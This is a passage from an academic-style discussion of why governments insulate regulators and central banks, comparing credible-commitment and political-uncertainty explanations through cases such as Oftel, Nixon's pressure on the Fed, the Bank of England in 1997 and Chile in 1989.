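| Strong | 2% | 2% |

The combination of current conservative control and past conservative weakness explained adoption of the veto. Neither conservative control alone nor a recent rise in spending did. Constitutional amendments are also a good place to look for coalitions guarding against rivals, because amendments last. No state that adopted the veto had later rescinded it.

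The statistical support is modest, however. De Figueiredo reports p-values of 0.05 and 0.07 for the key result in the two main versions of the analysis, using one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double these values, putting both above the usual 5% threshold. The argument depends only on conservative legislators having believed that the line-item veto would reduce spending, so it matters less that economists disagree about whether it does so at all.

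Vakilifathi (2021), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested the idea by experiment. US state legislators and legislative staff each chose how they would want a government programme run, both with and without electoral uncertainty. Under uncertainty, they were more likely to favour two of the four insulation strategies in the experiment: using an independent agency and splitting the programme among several agencies.

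The experiment helps with a weakness of the historical studies, in which states that differ in party strength also differ in many other ways. Its own weakness is that legislators give up no power when they choose an agency's structure in a survey, but in real life they would. As *Strategic Delegation* points out, researchers also disagree about what electoral uncertainty means. De Figueiredo uses the term for an even contest. By that definition, a party that is almost certain to lose faces little uncertainty, yet it is the most eager to insulate agencies. It is safer to ask directly how much of the future a group expects to spend out of office.

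### What to look for

Five facts would support the claim that a coalition is guarding against rivals.

1. There is a rival one can name, with different aims. Manifestos and voting records are useful here, and so is a history of reversals like the one on tariffs. If the opposition wants the same policy, the coalition has little to guard against.
2. The coalition has a real chance of losing office, and of staying out for long enough to matter. Past elections give a rough idea, and researchers have built measures of replacement risk to compare countries.
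3. It creates the body shortly before an expected defeat, as Chile's military rulers did with an independent central bank in 1989. An early date is weaker evidence against the explanation in the United States, where a group may get only one chance to pass a law and has to take it.
4. The first appointees are friends who share the coalition's aims, preferably with terms that run well past the next election.
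5. The law contains detailed procedures that keep the agency on its original course, and the agency's supporters were the ones who asked for them.

The first two matter most, because without them there is no motive. The other three are clues about whether the coalition acted on that motive, and each has innocent explanations. For example, most governments appoint people they like, and lawmakers also write detailed rules to protect citizens from arbitrary officials. It is harder to find an innocent explanation when a coalition appoints its friends to ten-year terms in its last month in office.

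### British telecoms

When Margaret Thatcher's government sold just over half of British Telecom in 1984, it created a regulator, the Office of Telecommunications (Oftel), outside the ordinary government departments. According to Vogel's history, one motive for independent regulators was fear of capture by Labour. We can check that explanation against the facts of the case.

The rival in this case was Labour, which opposed the sale and promised in its 1983 manifesto to take privatised assets back into public ownership. Labour had governed for about eleven of the fifteen years before Thatcher took office, so the Conservatives had a real chance of losing power, but their landslide in 1983 made the risk less immediate. The timing therefore does not suggest that the government was protecting its policy because it expected to leave office soon.

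The regulator's design gives mixed evidence. The minister appointed the first Director General of Oftel, Bryan Carsberg, a professor of accounting and not a party figure. The director's term could not exceed five years, so a Labour government elected in the late 1980s could soon have chosen its own. British Telecom's licence gave more durable protection, because Oftel could change it only with the company's agreement or after a reference to the competition authority. This restriction would have slowed a Labour minister, but it would also have reassured potential shareholders.

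The case is also a problem for Moe and Michael Caldwell's claim that insulation of the American kind is not available in parliamentary systems because a government with a majority can pass a new law whenever it likes. Thatcher's ministers may have been wasting their time, but even a low legal barrier can be useful. A minister who controls an ordinary department can change policy with a private instruction, while one who faces an independent regulator may need to pass a bill and defend the change in Parliament and the press. Vogel's account is evidence that ministers had Labour in mind, but it does not show that this was their main reason, since they also wanted to sell a company.

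### How the protection can fail

Insulation protects a rival's appointees as well as a coalition's own. Members of the US Federal Trade Commission serve seven-year terms, so a party that holds the presidency for eight years can replace all five, and up to three may belong to the same party. When the law still protected commissioners from dismissal, a party returning to the presidency after those eight years could have faced a majority of opponents it could not remove.

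In the earlier example, suppose an insulated body is worth 0.7 a year to a group when its members are friendly but only 0.2 when they are a rival's. If each side appoints the members half the time, insulation is worth 0.45 a year on average, which is less than keeping control is worth to a group with p = 0.5. Evenly matched rivals are therefore worse off giving members secure posts, unless something else holds the policy in place when the members change. This may be why Moe emphasized detailed laws, professional staff and the courts, none of which depends on protecting particular appointees from dismissal.

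A rival may also repeal the law, if the country's veto players allow it. But even insulation that may not last can be worthwhile for a group that expects to be out of power most of the time. With q = 0.7 and p = 0.5, insulation is worthwhile only if it remains in force for more than about 43% of the time the rival governs. With p = 0.2, the figure falls to about 11%. A group with poor prospects might therefore set up an insulated body that it expects its rivals to abolish fairly soon.

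Rivals often have easier methods than repeal, such as withholding an agency's funding. Shepsle (1999), in *The political economy of state reform*, argued that public institutions are political from their founding charters to their annual budgets, and that it is wrong-headed to try to insulate economic policy from politics. Shepsle wanted reformers to take politicians' motives as given and design institutions around them. That is good advice for founders, since a rival who benefits from an agency has less reason to attack it.

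Rivals may leave each other's programmes alone even without insulation. In a second game, de Figueiredo let each group either overturn or tolerate the other's programme, and assumed that a group that overturned one could never expect tolerance again. Each group gets 1 a year when only its own programme is running, and a smaller amount when both are. If both groups value next year at 90% of this one and each wins half the time, a truce can hold as long as the smaller amount is above 0.55. If one group wins nine times in ten, that amount must be above 0.91, because the stronger group has little to fear from retaliation.

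Close competition can make insulation unnecessary. If two evenly matched parties have left each other's agencies alone for decades, the risk of losing the next election is not enough to explain a new proposal to insulate one of those agencies. Either the truce has broken down, or the agency's supporters have reason to think it will not protect them.

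## Separating the two explanations when both seem to fit

Fear of Labour is one possible explanation for Oftel's independence. *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) treats British telecoms as a commitment problem in a country whose constitution gives investors no protection against the government. Both explanations are plausible, partly because a change of government can cause both political uncertainty and a commitment problem.

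### Why one fact can support both

In the strict form of time inconsistency, the same people change course once others have acted. But an investor loses just as much if a new government breaks the promise. The power station, for example, costs 150 to build and run, and earns 160 if prices stay as promised but only 60 if the government cuts them. If the present ministers would certainly keep their word and the opposition would certainly cut prices, the investor's expected profit is 10 − 100r, where r is the chance that the opposition takes over in time to cut them. The investor therefore expects a loss once r is above 10%.

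A government in this position feels no temptation itself, but it still has a reason to insulate the regulator because it has to convince investors and guard against a rival. Gilardi counts this as a credibility problem, since the government's preferences change whenever different parties take office. Strausz (2010), in *The Political Economy of Regulatory Risk*, distinguished more sharply between a lack of self-commitment and a lack of "other-commitment". On that view, the chance of losing office makes self-commitment less pressing, because someone else may make future decisions.

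The fact that agencies are more independent in countries where power changes hands often therefore proves little. The American legislators in *Strategic Delegation* favoured independent agencies when elections were uncertain, but this also proves little, because they may have been worried about their successors or about people who had to rely on the programme.

It can help to ask whether the government would still want an independent body if it had no serious rival, and whether it would still want one if no investor, lender or worker had to trust the government. If the answer to both questions is no, the decision depends on both motives, and it would be a mistake to choose between them.

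### Where the predictions differ

The table shows what to expect if only one of the explanations is at work.

| | Credible commitment | Political uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Whom must the body convince? | People about to act on a promise, such as investors | Nobody outside the coalition |
| Who gets the first appointments? | People less open to the temptation than the government | People who share the government's aims |
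| Would a government sure of staying in power insulate? | Often | No |
| What does the opposition say? | It has little quarrel with the goal | It objects, because the body would restrain it in office |
| What does the law contain? | A broad goal that outsiders can check | Detailed procedures |
| What happens as turnover rises? | Independence rises steadily | Independence rises, then falls |

If governments insulate agencies to make their promises credible, they should give the most independence to the agencies whose promises matter most to investors. Gilardi therefore expects regulators of electricity and telecoms to be more independent than regulators of food safety, because a firm can't easily recover the money it has spent building a network. Comparing electricity and food regulators within one country helps separate the two explanations. Both regulators face the same elections, so the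 risk of a change of government can't by itself explain why one is more independent. The comparison isn't perfect, because the parties may disagree about electricity and agree about food.

In the inflation example, a government that puts a value of 5 on surprise inflation delivers 5% inflation. Suppose the opposition's value is 8. If the government appoints a banker who shares its value of 5, inflation will stay at 5% after the government loses office instead of rising to 8%. This protects the government from its rival but not from its own temptation to create surprise inflation. A banker with a value of 1 would be worth appointing even if there were no opposition. The banker's views are best compared with the government's record in office, because its manifesto probably sounds strict already.

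It also matters who makes later appointments. Lohmann's *Federalism and Central Bank Independence* describes how politicians can influence a central bank by threatening its status or by appointing people who share their electoral and party goals. A government that makes the bank hard to abolish but keeps choosing loyalists to run it has done little to bind itself.

If a government with a safe majority insulates an agency, fear of rivals is a poor explanation. This is probably the most informative row in the table. But if a secure government keeps control of an agency, that doesn't rule out a commitment problem, because the government may hope to solve it through its reputation.

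The opposition's reaction is weaker evidence, because oppositions object to most things. A promise to reverse the policy is more informative if it was made before anyone proposed the new body than a hostile speech afterwards. Support is ambiguous too, since the opposition might share the government's wish to reassure investors or might expect to need the protection itself.

The contents of the law are probably the weakest guide. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, a World Bank comparison of five countries, describes a tension between committing to stable rules and responding to new circumstances. Some countries' institutions let them give a regulator substantial discretion. In others, investors may trust only precise rules, so a detailed law can be a sign of commitment. Looking at what the details protect helps separate the two explanations. A formula for a company's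 prices reassures investors, while a list of steps the agency must take before weakening a pollution rule protects the policy from a later government.

### What rapid turnover does

The last row of the table shows how Gilardi separates the explanations statistically. His measure of replacement risk multiplies how often governments fall by how much their party make-up varies over seven years. Italy's governments of the late 1970s fell often, but their party make-up changed little, so the replacement risk was not high.

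As this risk rises, a promise becomes less believable because a government has more occasions to break it. If governments insulate agencies to make their promises believable, agency independence should keep rising with the risk.

A party guarding against rivals has to consider how soon it will return to office. In the earlier example, where an insulated agency is worth 0.7 a year to the party, insulation lowers the party's payoff by 0.3 in each year in office and raises it by 0.7 in each year out. Suppose the party cares about the next eight years. If it expects to stay in office throughout, it loses 2.4 by insulating. If it expects to leave office at once and stay out, it gains 5.6. But if it is about to lose office and the two parties then swap places every two years, it gains only 1.6, because it will be in office and bound by the insulation for half of that time.

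Among European regulators, Gilardi did find a rise followed by a fall. This is real support for the political-uncertainty explanation, but there are several reasons to be careful with it:

- The commitment explanation can produce a similar shape. Keefer and Stasavage (1998), in *When does delegation improve credibility?*, argued that, in countries with checks and balances, delegation adds most to credibility when political instability is moderate. One possible reason is that nobody trusts an agency that the next government but one may abolish.
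- A truce would also reduce insulation. In de Figueiredo's model, parties in systems with few veto points are most likely to cooperate when elections are most uncertain.
- Both explanations predict a rise at first, so only the countries with the highest turnover can separate them.
- Gilardi used each country's average risk over forty years. A government that created a regulator in a particular year may have had much better or worse prospects than that.

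For a single case, the party's own prospects of returning are more useful than the national average.

### The dispute over veto players

Scholars of central banks tend to think that delegation works only where several veto players must agree to reverse it. If one party can revoke the bank's independence on its own, workers and investors have no more reason to trust the bank than the party. Lohmann used this argument to explain why the Bundesbank could better resist politicians who disagreed with one another. Keefer and Stasavage (2002) likewise argued in *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments* that multiple veto players are crucial for central bank independence to solve credibility problems.

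Scholars of regulation often expect the opposite, that regulators will be less independent in countries with many veto players. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecoms in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and asked how much room political institutions leave for a government to expropriate a company through regulation. If several veto players must agree to change the rules, investors are already fairly safe, and an independent agency adds less protection.

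Gilardi noticed that if veto players can protect a decision to delegate, as the central bank argument assumes, it is unclear why they can't protect other decisions just as well. In Western Europe, he found that veto players were associated with more independence for central banks but less for regulators, and he called the difference a puzzle.

One possible answer is that some policies are easier to write down than others. A legislature can put a price formula for electricity in a law, and veto players will then protect the formula itself. It can't sensibly fix interest rates for the next ten years, because the right rate depends on events. Veto players can instead protect the law that determines who sets the rates. Keefer and Stasavage's *The limits of delegation* makes a related distinction between credibility and policy stability. Freezing an old policy does not make people believe a promise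 to respond well to new events.

This would not explain every case. Gilardi reports that in Latin America, unlike in Western Europe, countries with many veto players were more likely to create independent regulators. The relationship between veto players and independence may also have nothing to do with credibility. In Hallerberg's *Veto Players and the Choice of Monetary Institutions*, one-party governments in unitary states prefer dependent central banks because they control policy and voters can tell who is responsible for it. In coalitions and federal states, control is shared and voters find it harder to tell who is responsible.

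Public punishment, as well as law, can deter politicians from taking a power back. Lohmann criticised scholars for assuming, in effect, that the penalty for overriding a monetary institution is either infinite or zero. In her account, it depends on whether the public notices and punishes politicians, and some breaches pass without anyone caring. A country with one veto player, such as Britain, can therefore have an agency that people trust.

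The number of veto players, though, is of little use for diagnosing motives. Both sides' arguments apply equally to a party guarding against rivals. That number affects whether insulation is worth having, whichever fear the government has.

### When both parties want an independent agency

*Politically Induced Regulatory Risk and Independent Regulatory Agencies* (Strausz 2017) analyses a case in which the same agency serves both motives. Two parties compete to regulate a monopoly that knows its own costs better than they do. Both care about consumers and profits, but one gives profits more weight. Unless they reach an agreement before the election, the winner regulates as it likes.

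The parties disagree about how much the firm should produce if its costs are high. A low-cost firm can pretend to have high costs, so the regulator has to leave it some profit to give it a reason to report its costs truthfully. This profit grows with the output that the regulator allows a high-cost firm. The party that cares less about profits therefore wants a high-cost firm to produce less.

Suppose the price customers will pay for the last unit is 100 minus total output, and the firm's costs are equally likely to be 20 or 40 a unit. One party ignores profits, and the other gives them half the weight it gives consumers. In Strausz's model, the party that ignores profits wants a high-cost firm to produce 40 units, and the other wants 50. Each party's expected loss from the wrong output is a quarter of the squared distance from its ideal, so it loses nothing if it wins and 25 if its rival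 does. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects to lose 12.5. An agency that always sets the high-cost firm's output at 45 reduces each party's expected loss to 6.25.

Both parties prefer any output between about 43 and 47 to waiting for the election. But an informal promise to choose 45 would fail, because the winner could gain 6.25 by moving to its own ideal. The parties can solve this problem by writing the compromise into the objective of an agency that neither controls. Each party then binds itself as well as its rival, which it would not do if it were sure to win.

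Several conditions have to hold for both to gain:

- The election must be uncertain. If the party that cares more about profits has a 90% chance of winning, both still gain from a fixed output between about 46.8 and 49.5, but the total benefit is smaller and the compromise is much closer to the favourite's ideal.
- There must be a middle course that both prefer to a gamble between the extremes. In the model this is always so, because extra output is worth less and less to consumers. The 2010 version concluded that the parties could remove all the risk only if their views were close enough or their chances of winning were suitably uneven. The 2017 version drops that restriction.
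- The gain must exceed the cost of negotiating. If the parties' ideals were 40 and 42, a compromise would gain each of them only 0.25, and they might not bother.
- The winner must be unable to replace the agency or rewrite its objective. Strausz assumes this, and suggests that outside courts or repeated dealings between the parties could help to enforce it.

Fixing output can differ from splitting the difference over how much weight profits deserve. When the demand curve is not a straight line, the election gamble can make average output higher or lower than that compromise would, and one party may like the change. Both parties still prefer a fixed output equal to that average over the gamble, so they can agree on it.

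The timing in this model differs from that in Moe's argument. For any given distance between the parties, they gain most from a compromise when the race is closest. As Strausz notes, a party that simply wants to entrench its own policy has most to gain when it is certain to lose.

Strausz's example is the American post office. Before 1970, the Postmaster General sat in the President's cabinet and usually left when the presidency changed parties, while Congress set postal rates. The Postal Reorganization Act of 1970 transferred control of rates to a five-member commission with at most three members from one party. President Nixon credited support from both parties, which fits the model. But the Act also followed a postal strike so disruptive that Nixon called in the armed forces, and legislators may have supported it mainly to end the crisis.

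Voters can benefit from smaller swings as well. Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argued that a majority of voters usually does better with some insulation, even if the agency has no special expertise and does not share their views. For example, the typical voter's ideal policy might be 0, while presidents choose −5 or +5 with equal probability and the agency wants 10. If the president alone sets policy, its average squared distance from 0 is 25. If the agency has a fifth of the influence, that average falls to 20, though too much agency influence would leave the voter worse off. A popular, bipartisan agency may therefore have been insulated for reasons unrelated to investors.

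### Other explanations to rule out

Technical complexity does not by itself explain independence, since a ministry can employ experts too. But Stephenson notes that officials may put less effort into becoming expert if politicians are always ready to overrule them. This could justify independence over technical decisions, such as whether a drug is safe, even when politicians have no promise to make credible and no rival to guard against. This explanation is less convincing when politicians also let the agency choose its goals.

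Avoiding blame is a more likely motive where failures are visible and the government gets little credit for success. The Swedish medicines regulator scores 0.69 on Gilardi's index of formal independence, while the Spanish electricity regulator scores 0.44. If the aim were to reassure investors, the electricity regulator should score higher. Gilardi mentions blame-shifting as one incentive that might matter in fields like medicines. It would suggest blame-shifting if ministers handed over only the unpopular decisions, or kept influencing the agency in private while disowning it in public.

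Adoption dates can suggest that governments copied one another. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, observed that Europe had only a few independent regulators in the early 1980s and a great many by the end of the century. If a government adopts a neighbour's model although nothing has changed in its own elections or its need for investment, neither political uncertainty nor credible commitment is a very convincing explanation. But a government may also adopt the same solution because it has the same problem, so a similar statute isn't enough to prove imitation.

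Outside pressure can be the hardest to separate from commitment. The Maastricht Treaty made a more independent central bank a condition of joining the euro, so a government might have accepted one mainly to join. Kern and Seddon (2020) argue that sovereign lenders use central bank independence to divide control over economic policy, which makes it harder for a government to act against its creditors. A lender that demands independence is also one the government has to convince, so the government may have wanted a way to make its promise believable, or it may have given in to a condition it would have preferred to avoid. Drafts of the law from before the lender got involved could help show which.

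### Common errors of diagnosis

Official speeches are a poor guide to motive, because a minister who fears the opposition has good reason to talk about stability and trust instead. When Gordon Brown spoke of political manipulation in 1997, he did not say whose. Private papers, rejected drafts and records of who lobbied for a clause are better evidence.

Inferring politicians' motives from later results is also a mistake. Spiller and Vogelsang report that investment in British telecoms jumped after the reforms. That is consistent with a successful commitment, but competition or new technology could also have attracted the money, and ministers may have been trying to protect their policies from a future Labour government. A fall in investment would not have shown that ministers never meant to reassure investors. Low inflation under an independent central bank is hard to interpret for the same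 reason, because public dislike of inflation may explain both the low inflation and the bank's independence.

Later election results can also mislead. The Conservatives governed for thirteen years after they created Oftel, but ministers in 1984 could not have known that they would. Polls, by-elections and private forecasts from the time are better evidence of how worried they were about losing power.

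## Judging central bank cases

Central banks are the standard case of self-binding, and the inflation example showed why, in theory, they pass the first two checks. The answers to the other two vary by country, because they depend on whether the central bankers are free of the temptation and of government control, and on what the government would lose by overriding them.

Blinder doubted that central bankers feel the temptation to inflate in practice. Politicians may feel it, and American presidents have left unusually good records of their dealings with the Federal Reserve.

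### What Nixon wanted from the Fed

For *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings, phone calls and other contacts with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. A president may just want advice in a recession, so the count doesn't measure pressure. Drechsel therefore built the analysis around one episode in which the purpose of the contacts seems clear.

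Nixon blamed tight money for losing the 1960 election. In late 1971, a year before standing for re-election, he pressed Arthur Burns, a friend he had appointed to chair the Fed, to expand the money supply. Nixon taped his conversations, and Burns wrote in his diary that he was convinced "the President will do anything to be reelected". Between Burns's appointment and the 1972 election, members of the Fed's rate-setting committee cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy than the committee adopted. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, they cast 17, 12 of them for easier policy.

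Drechsel then used a statistical model of how contacts, interest rates, prices and output moved from quarter to quarter. The model isolates surprises in which contacts and prices rise while interest rates fall, and Drechsel assumes that such a surprise was the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971. After ten extra contacts in a quarter, interest rates are about one percentage point lower at first, and prices are about 4% higher several years later. Nixon and Burns had 34 contacts in the second half of 1971. Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure, or 17 extra contacts over six months, raises prices by about 7% over a decade. There was little sign of higher output or lower unemployment, as in the bad outcome of the inflation model.

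Drechsel's method counts only surprises that raise prices, so the rise itself is assumed and only its size and persistence are findings. The estimate also depends heavily on 1971, when Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold. To check whether this affected the result, Drechsel estimated a general inflationary shock for that year without the data on contacts, and it raised prices only briefly. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s as a second episode gave results similar to the original estimate.

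The economist Robert Hetzel raised a more difficult objection. He argued that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power, not on monetary policy. Burns might therefore have eased policy without much prompting. Drechsel replies that Hetzel wrote before Burns's diary became public and did not discuss estimates that policy at the time was much easier than the economy warranted. But those estimates don't settle the matter, because a chair with a mistaken theory of inflation could also have made policy too easy.

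The tapes are still good evidence that at least one elected politician felt the temptation strongly. The third check also failed in this episode without any change in the law. Nixon chose a friend and kept calling him. He did not have to dismiss anyone, as President Trump tried to do in the case behind the Supreme Court's narrow ruling of June 2026. Such pressure is fairly common. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* cites research on 118 central banks in the 2010s, which found that about 10% faced political pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal independence.

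### Independence and low inflation

The classic evidence that independence works comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared sixteen rich countries. The scatterplot that textbooks took from it, as in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, uses average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% a year, while New Zealand and Spain, which had the least, averaged about 8%. Alesina and Summers found little connection between independence and growth or unemployment, which suggested that a country could have lower inflation without slower growth or higher unemployment.

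Sixteen countries is a small sample, and only a few of them had very independent banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists other weaknesses of the early studies. Some, for example, mixed years of fixed and floating exchange rates, even though a central bank defending a fixed rate has little choice over inflation. Garriga, in *Central Bank Independence in the World*, added almost 100 countries usually left out of earlier research and found that the link between independence and inflation was very sensitive to the choice of countries.

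More recent researchers can follow each country as its law changes. In *Long run inflation*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) used an index that scores the legal independence of central banks in 155 countries from 0 to 1, covering 1972 to 2023. In that time governments passed 348 reforms that raised independence and 95 that lowered it. They estimate that a country moving from 0.25 to 0.75 on the index eventually has annual inflation about 3.7 percentage points lower if it is an advanced economy, and about 10 points lower if it is a developing one.

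Much of this effect arrives slowly because inflation tends to persist. About 65% of any fall carries over from one year to the next, so the effect grows to nearly three times its first-year size over roughly a decade. A researcher who looked only at the year after a reform would miss most of it.

A move from 0.25 to 0.75 is also larger than most countries have made. The average score for advanced economies rose from about 0.48 in the 1970s to 0.77 in recent years. If the estimates are right, this rise would have lowered inflation by around two points. That is useful but much less than the total fall in inflation in these countries since the 1970s, so other causes must have mattered too.

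The effect also depends on the country's politics. Jung and colleagues studied the same period and found that reforms restrained the growth of the money supply in democracies, but not significantly in autocracies. They found little or no effect in countries with inflation targets, perhaps because most of those countries already had independent banks. According to Gilardi, Keefer and Stasavage found that independence lowered inflation only where checks and balances were relatively strong. In *The limits of delegation*, they concluded that the value of checks and balances for credibility depends partly on whether the veto players have delegated to an independent agency. These results fit the commitment explanation reasonably well, since a law restrains only a government that would suffer for ignoring it, and an autocrat can tell the governor what to do despite the law.

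### Posen's objection

Public dislike of inflation may explain both low inflation and independent central banks. In Germany, this dislike went back to the hyperinflation of 1923. Gilardi cites Bernd Hayo, who found that central bank independence is correlated with public attitudes to inflation.

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, made a more specific version of this argument, about banks and other financial firms. Inflation hurts these firms more than it hurts most businesses, they talk to central bankers often, and they can defend a central bank when it raises interest rates and people lose their jobs. Posen argued that governments grant independence where this lobby is strong, and that a law granting independence will have little effect over the long run unless the financial sector or some other political force defends it.

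Posen could not measure the lobby's strength directly, so he built an index from four features of a country. The score rises if banks may combine different kinds of financial business, if someone other than the central bank supervises them, and if the country is federal. It falls as the legislature divides into more parties. In 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989, higher scores went with more independent central banks and lower inflation. Once Posen controlled for the score, independence no longer had a significant relationship with inflation. A score one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between countries, went with inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower.

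This is a serious challenge to the early studies, but the four measures gave mixed results individually. Freedom for banks to combine different businesses predicted independence but did not significantly predict inflation. Supervision by another body predicted inflation but did not significantly predict independence. Only federalism clearly predicted both, and it also gives a country more checks and balances. Posen's results may therefore partly reflect the effect of checks and balances that Keefer and Stasavage found later, and have less to do with bankers.

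Athanasopoulos and colleagues' method deals with part of the objection. It allows each country its own average level of inflation, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the country, such as a long-standing fear of inflation. The effect of a change in public mood is harder to remove. SUERF's *The political economy of reforms in central bank design* notes that reforms tend to follow periods of high inflation, so voters who are tired of rising prices could cause both a reform and a later fall in inflation. Athanasopoulos and colleagues therefore took account of inflation in the previous four years. They also predicted each central bank's independence partly from that of central banks in neighbouring countries and from whether its country had recently had an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme, and reached similar results. The IMF predictor is not ideal, because these programmes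 usually require budget cuts, which can lower inflation by themselves.

Independence probably lowers inflation somewhat, and does so more reliably where somebody powerful wants lower inflation. Posen argued that independence works jointly with political support. Thirty years later, he co-edited *Central bank independence in practice* with Cochrane and Wilcox, which grew out of a conference on why the Fed's independence should be secured.

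Posen's article also challenges the idea that independence benefits everyone. If people believe a promise of low inflation, reducing inflation should cause little unemployment. Posen cites several studies, including his own, which found that reducing inflation caused at least as much unemployment in countries with more independent central banks as in those with less independent ones. Some groups would then gain from independence at the expense of others, and would have reason to protect it from the losers.

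### Independence as protection against rivals

Several scholars have used political uncertainty to explain central bank independence. Gilardi quotes John Goodman's 1991 conclusion that politicians usually want to keep their freedom of action, but will make the central bank independent in order to bind their successors when they expect a short time in office. In 1998, Lohmann accepted the credibility argument but added that politicians are also motivated by the prospect of being in opposition themselves.

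In Alex Cukierman's 1994 version, a government that controls the central bank can make it create money to pay for programmes. If the parties disagree about which programmes are worthwhile, the one in office may want to deny its opponents this source of money. Suppose that each party values its own programme at 10 and its rival's at nothing, and that creating money to pay for either programme causes inflation that harms each party by 6. A party then gains 4 when it governs and loses 6 when its rival does, so it is better off with an independent bank if it expects to govern less than 60% of the time. Two evenly matched parties would therefore both want one. Each would still create money if it were sure of staying in power, so neither wants an independent bank to guard against its own temptation.

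Goodman's argument implies that independence should be more common where governments expect to lose office, but the statistics do not clearly support this. Gilardi found that before the 1990s West European central banks were less independent where replacement risk was higher, a pattern he did not find among regulators. An earlier study that he cites found more independence where party politics was less stable. Neither result is easy to apply to particular decisions, and some of the laws, such as the Bundesbank's from 1957, are older than the forty years over which Gilardi averaged the risk.

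### What Maastricht hides

European reforms of the 1990s are poor evidence for either explanation. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 required countries that wanted the euro to stop giving their central banks instructions, to guarantee governors at least five years in office, and to end central bank lending to governments. National laws soon became very similar. Treating each country's reform as a separate decision would therefore count one decision about a dozen times. Gilardi found that veto players and replacement risk were both related to independence before the treaty but no longer explained the differences between countries afterwards.

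Domestic motives may still explain why a government signed the treaty. It may have wanted to borrow the Bundesbank's reputation for low inflation, which would be self-binding. It may have wanted to restrain its opponents, who would find a treaty much harder to leave than a national law to repeal. Or it may have wanted the euro. The text of the law is the same in all three cases. Plans from before the treaty, and any independence the government granted beyond what the treaty required, are better evidence of its motive.

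The best cases for distinguishing the two explanations are countries that were free to choose whether to make their central banks independent. Britain had negotiated an exemption from the treaty's requirement, and Chile made its decision before the treaty existed.

### Britain in 1997 and Chile in 1989

The Bank of England and the Central Bank of Chile have similar mandates today, but they became independent in very different circumstances. The Federal Reserve (2024) describes the Bank of England's mandate as monetary and financial stability, and the Central Bank of Chile's as low, stable inflation and a stable, efficient financial system.

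| | Bank of England | Central Bank of Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A new government with a majority of 179 | A military regime that had lost a plebiscite in October 1988 |
| Timing | Announced on the government's fourth day after appointing the Chancellor; law in force from June 1998 | Law published in October 1989; election in December; handover in March 1990 |
| Who sets the inflation target | The government | The bank's board |
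| Length of terms | Five years for the Governor, three for outside members | Ten years, with one of five seats falling vacant every two years |
| First members | A Governor whom the Conservatives had appointed, Bank officials and outside economists | Two from the regime's side, two from the opposition's, and a president acceptable to both |
| Votes needed to change the law | A simple majority | Four-sevenths of each chamber |
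| Stated reason | To end short-term political manipulation | To stop politicians from causing inflation |

Fear of rivals is a weak explanation for Labour's decision to give the Bank of England control of interest rates. Labour had just won a landslide, and the Conservatives did not want a very different monetary policy; their last Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, had aimed for inflation of 2.5% or less. John Major's Conservative government had trailed badly in the polls for more than four years and had good reason to expect a Labour government. If politicians free central banks mainly to restrain their successors, Major should have done it before the election. Instead, he rejected a proposal for independence from his Chancellor, Norman Lamont, as Margaret Thatcher had rejected one from Nigel Lawson. Perhaps Major thought that Labour could simply repeal the law, but his choice was still the opposite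 of what this explanation predicts.

Labour also had to convince lenders. Inflation had reached nearly 27% in 1975 under a Labour government, which had to borrow from the IMF the following year, and lenders had not seen the party in office since 1979. Long-term interest rates on government debt fell when Gordon Brown made the announcement, so lenders seem to have taken the promise seriously. Their reaction is consistent with Brown wanting to make a credible commitment, though it doesn't prove that this was his aim.

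The first appointments also fit this reading, since a party trying to entrench its own people would have chosen differently. Brown kept Eddie George, the Governor whose advice Clarke had rejected, and later gave him a second term. One of the first outside members, Alan Budd, had been the Treasury's chief economic adviser under the Conservatives.

By law, however, later governments still had considerable influence over the Bank. The Chancellor chose the four outside members, whose terms were short enough for a new government to replace all of them within one parliament. Any later government could also quite easily raise the inflation target publicly, although Brown's arrangement made it hard to manipulate interest rates quietly before an election. That design suits a government that distrusts short-term temptation, but would be a strange choice for one that wanted to dictate policy to its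 successors. The Conservatives opposed the reform at first and accepted it in 2000.

Britain has only one veto player, so the Bank's main protection is the political damage a government would suffer by overriding it. Voters and lenders would notice at once if a Chancellor used the emergency power to give the Bank instructions.

Other motives may have contributed to the decision. When the Bank raised interest rates four times between June and November 1997, Brown did not have to take the blame. He could have foreseen this, since he had raised rates himself on the day of the announcement. Fashion may also have made the decision easier. Guy Debelle, a former deputy governor of Australia's central bank, recalls in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* that independence was "all the rage" by 1994. Preparing for the euro is a less likely motive, because the government kept an emergency power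 over the Bank that the treaty would not have allowed. Credible commitment still fits best, since neither avoiding blame nor following fashion explains why Brown kept a strict Governor.

In Chile, by contrast, the evidence mostly favors political uncertainty. Boylan (1998) argued in *Holding Democracy Hostage* that authoritarian rulers who fear a populist future and know they are about to lose power will make the central bank independent to constrain later governments. The regime feared the coalition that was likely to win in 1989. That coalition included the Socialist party of Salvador Allende, and inflation had passed 500% in 1973, the last year of his left-wing government.

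The timing is the strongest evidence for the political uncertainty explanation, which predicts that a group able to choose when to insulate an agency will wait until it expects to lose power. The regime's 1980 constitution called for an autonomous central bank, but General Augusto Pinochet's government kept control of monetary policy for nine more years. It passed the necessary law only after losing the plebiscite on Pinochet's rule. A government that wants its own promises believed gains nothing by waiting until it is about to leave. The new board took over in December 1989, so the law constrained the regime for only about three months but its successors for years.

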